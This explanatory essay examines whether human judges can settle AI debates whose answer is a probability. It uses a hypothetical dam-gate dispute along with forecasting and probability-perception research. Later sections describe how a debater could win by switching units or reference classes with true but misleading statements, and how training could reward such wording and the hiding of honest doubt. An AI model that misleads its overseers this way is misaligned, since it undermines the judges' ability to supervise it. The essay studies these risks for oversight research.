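# Can human judges settle AI debates whose true answer is a probability?

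## Debate between AI systems and claims that are probabilities

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for their answers to a question, a human judge decides which won, and the verdict serves as the reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), working at OpenAI, described the method in *AI safety via debate*. Several of their worked examples have an answer that someone could in principle look up, such as which digit a picture shows or how many prime numbers lie below some limit. For many other important questions, such as whether a machine part will fail this year, the honest answer may be a probability. One engineer may say 30% and another 10%. Testing whether a human judge can settle such a dispute first requires deciding what would make one of the numbers right.

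### How debate works

In the simplest version, both agents see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction that can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent learns to raise its own chance of winning.

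The judge has far less information than the debaters. If the question rests on something too large for a person to take in, such as an enormous image or the whole internet, the agents reveal small pieces of it as they argue, and those pieces must be genuine. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin is never shown. To save human time, they would leave most verdicts in training to a reward predictor, a second model that learns to predict a judge's decisions from a smaller set of human verdicts. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

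Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge may never have thought of passports, but needs to assess only the last point in the exchange. A clearer example is one in which Alice gives a false count of the primes below some large number. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, and if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice has to divide it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge needs to do only some addition and subtraction and that one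 test, and Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick, polynomial-time checks can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, provided both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people can judge well enough. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them, with the liar committed in advance to one false digit.

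Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy to test whether having an opponent helps the judge. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The judge may question it, but no opponent points out what it left out. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) makes this comparison, using free-text debates in which debaters quote evidence to judges who have limited access to the source. Researchers usually measure how often judges reach the correct answer, which requires the experimenter to know that answer.

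### What would make 30% right

In a hypothetical debate, two AI systems disagree about a dam's spillway gate, which operators open to let floodwater past. Debater A says the gate has a 10% chance of failing this flood season, and Debater B says 30%. We assume that 30% is the best estimate the evidence allows.

A judge can't tell which debater is right by waiting for the outcome, because a 30% probability can't be observed. By the end of the season the gate will have failed or held, and both debaters allowed for both results. They also can't narrow the dispute to one decisive item, as in the dispute about primes, because that item is the gate's behaviour next month, which neither debater can reveal. The formal theory of debate has the same gap. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines debate error as the deviation between a debate's outcome and the question's true answer.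 To apply that definition to the spillway, someone must first supply the true answer and then say how to measure the distance from it. If B is right, for example, a verdict for A could count as simply wrong or as wrong by 20 percentage points.

Suppose engineers have tracked 1,000 spillway gates through one flood season, and 200 of them have the same old hoist design as the disputed gate.

| Gates on record | Number | Failed | Proportion |
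|---|---|---|---|
| Old hoist design | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Other designs | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All gates | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The correct probability can be defined as the proportion in a stated reference class, the group of similar cases to which the disputed one belongs. Among gates with the old hoist the proportion is 30%, and among all gates it is 10%. If the question names no class, both debaters are right, each about a different group. Naming one turns the claim into a count, which is the kind of claim the original theory of debate handles best. A debater who doubts the figure of 60 can challenge the other side until the dispute is about a single gate's maintenance record. But the count does not settle which class to use. The old-hoist gates look more relevant than the full thousand, but old-hoist gates on fast rivers may be more relevant still, and a debater can keep adding conditions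 until the class contains only one gate and the proportion is no longer useful.

A correct probability can also mean the best estimate from all the available evidence that bears on the gate, such as its design, the last inspection and the snow upstream. The stipulation uses this sense, under which B is right and A is wrong. The answer then depends on whose evidence counts, and when. If an inspector finds a cracked chain tomorrow, the best estimate may jump to 50%, but 30% is still correct today. A judge who has seen only the bottom row of the table could reasonably settle on 10%, so the verdict question (the exact question the judge must answer at the end) has to specify whether it concerns the evidence the debaters hold or the evidence they showed. Outside a stipulated example, someone would also have to work out the best estimate, and if a reliable person could do that, the dam's owner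 would have less need of a debate.

The last candidate is the number that a calibrated forecaster would give. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events to which they give a 30% probability happen. Calibration does not determine one number for the disputed gate, because two calibrated forecasters can give it different probabilities. A forecaster who gave 30% to each of the 200 old-hoist gates was calibrated on them, since 60 failed. A forecaster who gave 10% to each of the 1,000 gates on record was also calibrated, since 100 failed. On the disputed gate, the first forecaster agrees with B and the second with A. Calibration can still reveal that a forecaster is habitually overconfident, because it is measured over many forecasts.

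Forecasters therefore use a second measure, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the gate fails, A scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and B scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it holds, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.09. Averaged over the whole record, the lazy forecaster scores 0.09, while one who gave 30% to the old-hoist gates and 5% to the others scores 0.08. The finer distinction therefore improves the score, but only slightly and only over many gates. On a single gate, the outcome determines who scores better, and if B's number is right, A will score better seven times in ten. This matters a lot for any scheme that rewards debaters according to outcomes.

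The three definitions give the same probability when the reference class is large, everyone accepts it as the relevant one, and nobody knows anything further about the case. Insurance tables come close to meeting these conditions, but a forty-year-old gate with its own repair history does not. For the gate, a decision-maker most needs the best estimate from the evidence, which is also the hardest of the three for a judge to check.

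### When one number hides ignorance

Some analysts would reject the choice between 10% and 30%. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in a brief on catastrophic AI risk that a single probability is often the wrong tool where ignorance outweighs randomness. It gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one side certainly has a star, which gives 1/6, and as many as four might have one, which gives 4/6. CSET calls the 1/6 Belief, the degree of confidence that the evidence supports, and the 4/6 Plausibility, what remains after you remove the counter-evidence. The gap between them measures ignorance. When nothing is unknown, both equal the ordinary probability.

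The spillway dispute could take this form if the records were different. Suppose the only comparable cases are ten sister gates, of which one failed, seven held, and the files for two are missing. For a gate drawn at random from the ten, the Belief that it failed is 1/10 and the Plausibility is 3/10. A and B would then be defending the two ends of one interval, and a judge who had to pick a winner would discard the most useful finding, that somebody should look for the missing files. An interval may not be enough, though, because the dam's owner must still decide whether to pay for repairs. The probability at which repairs become worth their price may lie between 10% and 30%, in which case the owner will end up acting as if some single number were true.

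Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance, provided it can also argue successfully that the ignorance is justified. They also warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They concede that this failure is only partly measurable. A designer would notice agents that constantly plead ignorance, but might miss a question on which an agent should have admitted ignorance and its opponent could not show this. The running example sets the problem aside by stipulating that the evidence supports one best number.

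### The event's probability and the judge's confidence

A debate about a probability involves two uncertainties. The event probability is what the debaters argue about, such as the chance that a gate fails. The judge's credence is how sure the judge is, after hearing the arguments, that a given debater or answer is right. For example, a judge can be 90% sure that the right answer is a 30% chance of failure.

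The judge's credence in an answer and the probability stated in that answer can change separately. Suppose debater A puts the chance of failure at 10% and debater B puts it at 30%. If B argues badly, the judge's credence in "30%" may fall from 90% to 60% although neither debater has changed a number. Someone can also be almost certain of a probability that leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible, as most people are about the 50% chance of heads on a fair coin. A judge who has to act should combine the two quantities. With 90% credence in B's number and 10% in A's, the judge should treat the chance of failure as 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%.

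When a question has a definite answer, the only probability involved is the judge's credence, and experimenters can simply ask for it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges report probabilities so that they can express low confidence when a debate has told them little. The reasoning is that debate remains useful even when it cannot verify some answers, as long as judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways that a debater could exploit. The same form becomes ambiguous in the spillway debate. A judge who writes "30%" in a box marked "probability that B is right" may seriously doubt B's answer, or may have misread the box and agree completely with B that the probability is 30%. Calibration also becomes harder to check. About nine in ten of the verdicts that a calibrated judge gives with 90% confidence are correct, but counting the correct ones here requires first choosing among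 the definitions of a correct probability.

### What the original proposal left open

Irving and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty. In their game a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, which lets a short exchange represent an enormous tree of possible ones. This rule works badly for probabilities, because an argument for a probability often adds up several weak pieces of evidence. Say B bases the 30% on the gate's age, the old hoist and a wet forecast, and A shows that the forecast is out of date. The right response might be to lower the estimate to 27%, yet under the usual rule B has lost. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if a debater has overstated their confidence in it. They add that this would need experiments, "as probabilistic arguments are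 often difficult for humans to judge." They also suspect that arguments may combine separate lines of evidence correctly only if the judge understands how probabilistic reasoning works.

Random processes raise a more technical problem. A debater could support a number by simulating the flood season day by day. If the simulation were deterministic, the opponent could find a false step by repeated halving, as with the primes. But if each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose weather that looks plausible on every day but is very unlikely over the whole season. The opponent can sometimes expose this, for instance by showing that the random fluctuations fail to cancel as they should, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such a sign always exists. They left a natural debate protocol for random processes as an open question.

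### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

The question has become more pressing because AI systems, whose probabilities were once poor enough for a careful person to ignore, have improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional human forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Only the best bots, as a team, matched the professionals. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

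*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has changed his mind. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the cup as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

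A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified as unusually accurate. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. On this scale, an infallible oracle scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Even the best forecasters therefore leave a great deal uncertain. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that never did would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

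The ForecastBench comparison is weakened by the fact that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* therefore relies on a statistical adjustment that, by its own account, "grows less reliable over time." Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The firm, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has not found language models equal to them in its work for clients, though it grants that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin", which matches the 2025 results but not those of 2026. On short-term questions with a clear resolution, the evidence favours rough parity between the best AI forecasters and the best people.

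This removes a human judge's easiest safeguard, which was knowing more than the AI. An ordinary person who independently estimates the gate's chance of failure will probably do worse than the AI system under examination. AI forecasts will also be plentiful. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas anyone can put a question to an AI forecaster at once. Harford urges caution because forecasts are often attempts to shape the future, and the most powerful companies in the world control the systems that produce AI forecasts.

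A good tournament record is some reason to trust a system's next forecast, but it is weaker evidence on questions unlike those in the tournament. The dam's owner is likely to ask a conditional question, such as how much the risk would fall if a crew replaced the hoist before the floods. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the experts he spoke to still rated the systems below top superforecasters on conditional questions. Nobody can score a forecast of that reduction in risk against what happened, because the crew will either replace the hoist or leave it, and only one of those seasons will take place.

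## How people read a single stated probability

A judge has to understand what 10% and 30% refer to before choosing between them. Both debaters in the spillway dispute state a single-event probability, meaning a probability for one occasion, stated without reference to a group of similar cases. Weather forecasts are the most familiar examples. Researchers have asked the public several times what a stated chance of rain means, and many people give an answer that implies it is certain to rain.

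### A 30% chance of rain

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The cities differed in how long residents had been exposed to rain forecasts stated as probabilities. New York's mass media had given these probabilities since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s. In Milan they appeared only on the internet, and in Athens the mass media did not use them.

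Respondents imagined a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. They picked the most and the least appropriate of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. They then explained the forecast in their own words and said how high the probability must be for them to take an umbrella on a one-hour errand.

Meteorologists intend the reading about days, which is that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading, about a quarter chose time and a few chose region. In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third chose days. Time was the most common choice in each, and people there most often picked days as the least appropriate reading. "A percentage of days is most absurd," one Milanese said. Some respondents gave other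 interpretations, for example that 3 in 10 meteorologists expect rain, or that the number gives the amount of rain.

People who had spent more of their lives with rain probabilities were more likely to choose days, the correct reading, but the correlation was only 0.2. Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch meteorological institute's website, for example, explained a 30–70% chance as both "Possible" and "In some places".

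The multiple-choice question probably overstates the confusion, because it did not offer the simple answer that it may or may not rain, with a 30% chance that it does. Many respondents gave roughly that answer in their own words. People's readings of the forecast also made little difference to when they would take an umbrella. On average, those who chose days would take one at a 55.9% chance of rain, those who chose time at 53.5% and those who chose region at 50.6%.

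A later American test found the same two misreadings. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that the psychologist Susan Joslyn found many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean that it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. According to Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, Joslyn's team questioned 450 college students, and Joslyn said only about half of people know the correct meaning. That proportion is between the New York result and the European ones.

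### A missing class or an unclear event

Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the confusion to the missing reference class. If a speaker says "30%" without saying what it is 30% of, listeners supply a class from their own point of view. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist discovered this only after switching to counts of patients, which seemed to worry people less, and then asking how they had understood the percentage.

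A judge could misread the spillway forecast in the same way. Suppose operators open the gate 20 times in a season, and Debater B means that 30% of comparable gates fail at least once in a season. A judge who takes B to mean 30% of openings will expect six failures from B's estimate and two from A's. But if every opening carries the same independent risk, B's estimate implies about 1.8% of openings fail, since 1 − (1 − 0.018)²⁰ is roughly 0.3.

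A judge who reads the probability as a share of time will think the debaters disagree about whether the gate will be out of action for a tenth of the season or nearly a third of it. If the dam has ten gates, a judge who reads it as a share of area may think they disagree about whether one gate will jam or three. On all of these readings, the debaters seem to agree that something will fail. Five seasons without a fault would then seem to refute them both, although such a record is mild evidence for a low probability.

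An older study supports another explanation, that people understand the number but misunderstand which event it describes. As Gigerenzer and colleagues recount, Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students, about a 30% precipitation forecast in 1980. Only 3% thought it meant rain for 30% of the time, and 3% thought it meant rain over 30% of the area. Another 39% correctly chose a 30% chance of rain at any one particular point, such as your house, but 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. Those two events can have very different probabilities. If scattered showers are certain to cross a third of a region, a typical house has about a one-in-three chance of rain, but rain somewhere in the region is certain.

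Gigerenzer and colleagues agree that people understand the number, since most of their respondents could restate it correctly as a frequency, a chance or odds. They suggest that Murphy's students avoided the time and area options partly because the other two were longer and more carefully worded. They also disagree with Murphy about whether a probability needs a reference class. Murphy and a colleague had earlier explained a 3/10 chance of rain as indifference, on a single occasion, between receiving three dollars for certain and ten dollars if it rains. Gigerenzer and colleagues object that forecasters' accuracy is always measured over many days.

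That objection shows that checking a forecaster requires a reference class, but not that a forecast is meaningless without one. The stipulated 30% for the gate is an estimate for one occasion, and a person could bet on it. But the debaters would almost certainly argue from records, and for that they would need a reference class.

The event must be defined as carefully as the class. Suppose that, of the 60 failures among the 200 old-hoist gates, 40 were jams of less than an hour and 20 were gates that would not open when floodwater arrived. The proportion that failed is 30% if the short jams count as failures and 10% if they don't. A and B could then defend their numbers from the same 200 gates while agreeing on every fact, and defining the class more precisely would not help the judge see why their numbers differ.

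### A probability as a prediction of yes or no

Some people do not look for a class because they do not think the stated probability describes a group of cases. For *Conceptions of probability*, Konold (1983) interviewed 16 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts, who thought aloud as they answered questions about uncertain events. *Informal conceptions of probability* (Konold, 1989) proposed a model called the outcome approach to explain how some of these students answered. Someone who reasons this way takes a question about probability as a request to predict the next case. They predict yes or no, and consider the prediction right or wrong once they know the outcome.

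Konold first asked students what it means when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Several took it to mean that it would rain. "I take that as fact," one said of a probability that high. They read 100% as yes, 0% as no and 50% as meaning that the forecaster doesn't know, and they loosely rounded other numbers to the nearest of the three. One student said that anyone can announce a 50% chance by looking up at a cloudy sky. A few thought that the percentage measured the conditions that produce rain, and one wondered whether it meant 70% humidity.

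Next, Konold asked what the students would conclude if no rain fell after the 70% forecast. Six said the forecast must have been wrong. Two others suggested that it had been correct when the forecaster made it but that conditions had since changed.

In the last weather question, a forecaster had given a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and three of those days stayed dry. A calibrated forecaster should expect this record, and three students' answers reflected that. Nine called the forecaster only "pretty accurate", as if the three dry days were misses. Konold asked eight of the nine what the forecaster should have said on the dry days, and all eight wanted a lower number, usually below 50%. However, a person can misunderstand the percentage and still judge the record correctly. One student thought that 70% was the share of the area that would get wet, but still judged this forecaster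 "exactly right".

Konold found a related distrust of frequencies when the students had to say which side of an irregular six-sided bone was most likely to land upright. Five doubted that rolling it more often would help them decide. Konold then showed them the results of 1,000 rolls, in which side D came up 375 times, side B 279 times and side C 244 times. One student looked at the bone again and still chose C, because its shape seemed the most stable.

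A sample of sixteen students at one university is too small and narrow to show how common this way of thinking is, and most of the students mixed it with ordinary reasoning about frequencies. The interpretation was also Konold's own. To test it, Konold predicted how outcome-minded students would answer new problems, then interviewed 12 of the original students again and reports that their answers matched the predictions.

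A judge who reasons like this would have trouble seeing what the spillway debaters disagree about. Both 10% and 30% are well below 50%, so both debaters would seem to be predicting that the gate will hold, with B less certain than A. One of Konold's students said that "30% chance or less" would have been the right forecast for a day that turned out dry.

The difference could still decide what the dam's owner should do. Suppose a failure would cost $10 million and a $2 million repair would prevent it. The expected loss without the repair is $1 million if A is right and $3 million if B is right, so the repair is worth buying only if B is right. A judge who hears both estimates as predictions that the gate will hold has little reason to think the verdict matters, and may prefer A because A sounds more definite. The bone interviews also suggest that such a judge could give more weight to a description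 of one worn chain than to the record of 200 gates.

### A chance of winning and the size of the win

People also confuse how likely a result is with how large it will be. Election forecasts often give both numbers, and a candidate with a narrow expected lead can be a strong favourite to win. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) uses the example of a candidate with an expected 52% of the vote and a standard error of 2 percentage points. The expected share is one standard error above the 50% needed to win, so under a normal distribution the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning.

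Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether people can convert between a candidate's expected vote share and chance of winning. They gave 4,151 members of an American survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race, which showed the vote share, the chance of winning or both. Everyone then estimated both numbers. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, used real forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight during the 2016 presidential campaign. Their 1,244 participants saw one of the site's two numbers for Hillary Clinton and estimated the other.

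| Experiment | Number shown | Number estimated | Average estimate | Matching forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues | 87% chance of winning | Vote share | 64.6% | 55% |
| Westwood and colleagues | 55% vote share | Chance of winning | 59.6% | 87% |
| Urminsky and colleagues | 75.4% chance of winning | Vote share | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Urminsky and colleagues | 52.7% vote share | Chance of winning | 59.3% | 74.1% |

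In both experiments, people who saw a high chance of winning expected something like a landslide, while people who saw the vote share thought the race was much more open than the forecast implied. Few people just repeated the number they saw when asked for the other one. Westwood and colleagues found that, among respondents who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Across the whole experiment, 38% of respondents gave the same figure for both quantities, but that is a poor measure of confusion because it includes the 17% who answered 50% twice. That answer is correct for a tied race and is also an easy way to say "I don't know".

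The same error appears outside politics. Urminsky and colleagues found that people who saw a basketball team's chance of winning overestimated its predicted margin. To remove any doubt about the forecasting model, they then described a jar of 99 red and green marbles and a statistician who had drawn a sample of 20. A sample with 13 red marbles, for instance, implies about 63 red marbles in the jar and a 91% chance that most are red. Participants had enough information to calculate either number from the other, and earned more for accurate answers. They still overestimated the margin when they saw the chance, and underestimated the chance when they saw the margin.

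The political analyst Nate Silver attacked the election experiment, arguing that its respondents were underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman could not find the evidence for this, but one result supports it. Respondents who saw an 87% chance of winning put the candidate's likelihood of victory at only 69.9% on average. Yet they expected the candidate to take almost two-thirds of the vote. Matt Grossman, replying to Silver, suggested that people mentally lower a probability but still picture a landslide. The researchers disagree about whether these forecasts keep voters at home, and Gelman considers the question unsettled, but both teams found that people misread the probabilities.

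A gate's chance of failure can depend on a physical quantity much as a candidate's chance of winning depends on vote share. Suppose the gate fails if the peak load on its hoist exceeds the hoist's limit, and engineers can predict that load with a standard error of 10% of that limit. An expected load of 95% of the limit then gives about a 30% chance of failure, and an expected load of 87% gives about a 10% chance. A and B would disagree about the load by eight percentage points, and both would expect the hoist to work close to its limit. A judge who mistook the chance of failure for the load would imagine a hoist working at 10% or 30% of its limit, which sounds safe either way. Another judge might think the gate would lose 10% or 30% of its capacity. No experiment here involved a dam, so we can only guess which of these a judge would imagine.

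### How a debater could exploit a vague class

Nobody in these studies heard two sides argue about the number, and an opponent could clear up some of the confusion. Suppose A tells the judge that "gates like this one" fail about one time in ten. That is true of all the gates on record but not of those with the old hoist. If B only repeats that the right figure is 30%, the judge has two numbers and no way to choose between them. If B asks which gates A counted, A must admit that the count includes 800 gates with other designs and explain why the hoist does not matter. Debate then works much as Irving and colleagues hoped, because B has led the judge to a smaller question that the judge can check.

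A can make this harder by changing the unit. With 20 openings a season, A can say that the gate will open properly more than 98 times in 100. This is true even on B's estimate, but a judge who hasn't noticed the change from seasons to openings will probably hear it as support for A. B can instead switch to a longer period. If the chance of failure is 10% a season, as A claims, and seasons are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the next five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If B mentions the five seasons only in passing, the judge may think A has conceded nearly even odds of failure in a single season.

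A rule against false claims would not stop these statements, because they are all true. The opponent has to convert the figure back to a single season, and the judge has to follow the conversion. If the judge trusts the original phrasing more than the arithmetic, the misleading debater wins.

Some misreadings may never come up in the debate, because the judge, like the psychiatrist's patients, does not know there is anything to ask about. If a judge silently takes 10% to mean a tenth of the season and decides the dam can tolerate that, B loses without having had a chance to correct the misreading. Training could then reward A for wording that encourages the misreading, even if nobody designed A to mislead.

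## How people choose between two probabilities before the outcome is known

The judge in the spillway dispute has to rule before the floods come, so what happens to the gate can't be used as evidence. If the argument about maintenance records is hard to follow, the judge can still go by the two numbers and how each debater states them. Debater A's 10% sounds more definite because it is further from 50%, while Debater B's 30% may sound like the stronger claim because it is higher. One debater may also speak more confidently. These cues provide little evidence about the gate, but psychologists have found that they affect whom people believe.

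### High forecasts and low forecasts

A forecaster who gives the home team a 30% chance of winning a basketball game is exactly as sure of the result as one who gives it 70%, because the 30% forecast gives the visitors 70%. Yet people rate the two forecasters differently. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a press release from the American Marketing Association, describes eight studies in which Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince asked people to react to 70% or 30% forecasts of events such as a team winning a game, a share price rising or a book finding a publisher. Participants thought the 70% forecaster was more confident and more trustworthy, had done more research, and had made a more accurate prediction.

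In an explanation reprinted in the blog post *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), Bagchi and Ince argue that people think only about the event the forecast names. If that event is a home win, people take a 30% forecast as weak support for a home win and overlook that it is fairly strong support for a home defeat. They then mistake the forecaster's doubt about the event for doubt about the forecast.

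Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, describe a related effect. Even a low percentage draws attention to the event happening, whereas a word such as "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. An investor who hears that a share has a 20% chance of rising sharply may therefore take it as a hint to buy. Collins and Mandel also question the common method of asking people how credible a forecaster is when they have read only a short scenario and do not know the outcome, because they then have almost nothing to go on except the number. Their criticism concerned other experiments, but it applies here too. A judge who has heard two sides argue may rely on the number less.

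For the spillway, the effect of the numbers could depend on how the debaters word the event.

| Event | A's number | B's number | Who has the higher number | Who is further from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate fails | 10% | 30% | B | A |
| The gate holds | 90% | 70% | A | A |

If the judge favours high forecasts, A should give the chance that the gate holds and B the chance that it fails, although the two wordings are equivalent. The evidence for this is indirect, because Bagchi and Ince compared a number above 50% with one below it. The debaters' numbers for failure, 10% and 30%, are both below 50%, and a judge might find them equally weak.

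### Definite forecasts and confident advisers

Keren and Teigen (2001) reported in *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* that lay users of probability judgments prefer definite predictions. This preference is reasonable if the forecasters are calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong about one time in ten and has an average Brier score of 0.09, while one who says 70% is wrong three times in ten and scores 0.21. The more definite forecaster has given the listener more information. But any forecaster can say 90%, calibrated or not, and one who says it about events that happen only 70% of the time has an average score of 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%.

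Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested whether people prefer definite forecasts even when the forecaster is overconfident. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident ones. In all three, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

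The later experiments help explain why. Students thought the more confident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many stocks they thought each adviser had called in the right direction. Both impressions were related to which adviser they preferred. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge and of correct calls. The inference about correct calls can easily fail. If one adviser gives a stock a 70% chance of rising and another gives it 90%, they have picked the same direction, so they will either both be right or both be wrong.

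A judge who uses this shortcut would favour A, whose 10% is the more extreme number, and would be wrong under our stipulation. A could win this way without misstating any maintenance records. The experiment is not a close match, though, because the students had a series of judgments from each adviser, while a judge of one gate has only one number from each side.

### Doubt about the event and doubt about the advice

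Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found in 11 studies with 4,806 participants that advisers don't need to hide uncertainty, despite the confidence heuristic. They separated how certain the advice was from how confident the adviser sounded, which earlier work had often mixed together.

In most of the studies, people predicted the results of professional basketball or baseball games on the day of the game, and earned more if they were right. They received advice for each game and rated its quality. The advice was always good, because Gaertig and Simmons based it on well-calibrated betting markets. The blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes the results for different wordings:

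| Wording of the advice | Rating |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance" that the team will win | Better than a flat prediction that it will win |
| "About a 57% chance" | Better than a flat prediction |
| "I am X% confident" | Same as a flat prediction |
| The team will "probably" win | Worse than a flat prediction |
| "I am not sure but", before any advice | Worse than the same advice given confidently |

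Participants were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice. In the last two studies, they chose between an adviser who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate probability. When the second adviser gave the probability, 82.4% chose that adviser, compared with 16.2% when the second adviser made the flat prediction. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found a similar pattern for numerical estimates. In all but one of their studies, people were at least slightly more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own if it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

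These results are strong evidence that people will accept a probability, and that B loses nothing by giving one instead of saying the gate will fail. They are weaker evidence about how people choose between 10% and 30%. The blog post suggests that flat predictions may lack credibility because sports fans know that favourites sometimes lose, but both spillway debaters give probabilities. Gaertig and Simmons also found that people's preference for uncertain over certain advice grew as the stated probability rose. People may therefore reject false certainty and still prefer the bolder of two probabilities.

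B may have good evidence for 30% but know that the records are thin, and an honest debater would say so. If judges penalize B for admitting this, as they penalize "I am not sure", training will teach debaters to state the number firmly and leave out the doubt. That would undermine Irving and colleagues' suggestion that debaters state their confidence in each point.

Precision can help or hurt a debater, depending on the question the judge is asked. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on verbal and numerical estimates, describes a study by Teigen in which people found a narrow estimate more believable than a wider one that contained it. The narrow estimate cannot be more likely to be true, because the wide one is true whenever the narrow one is. Another group also chose the narrow estimate when Teigen asked which one made them more sceptical. A debater who says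 29.4% might therefore win if the judge is asked which debater is more believable, but lose if asked which is more doubtful. According to the review, people also expect precision in some fields, such as medicine, and distrust it in others, such as political forecasting.

### Which judges distrust confidence

Some people take high confidence as a bad sign. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, to measure whether participants stop to check their first thought. Less reflective people thought highly confident forecasters were more expert. More reflective people tended to think high confidence showed incompetence and that moderately confident forecasters were more expert. This reversal appeared both when people rated one forecaster and when they chose between two,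 and the studies covered financial advice, product performance and sport. It disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome really was close to certain.

This qualifies the case for the confidence heuristic, but reflective judges might still settle the spillway dispute correctly for the wrong reason, favouring B because 30% sounds suitably modest. If the gate had a new hoist and the evidence supported 5%, the same suspicion of bold numbers could lead them to reject the right answer. To accept 5%, they would need some sign that the situation allowed that much certainty, such as the low failure rate among gates of other designs.

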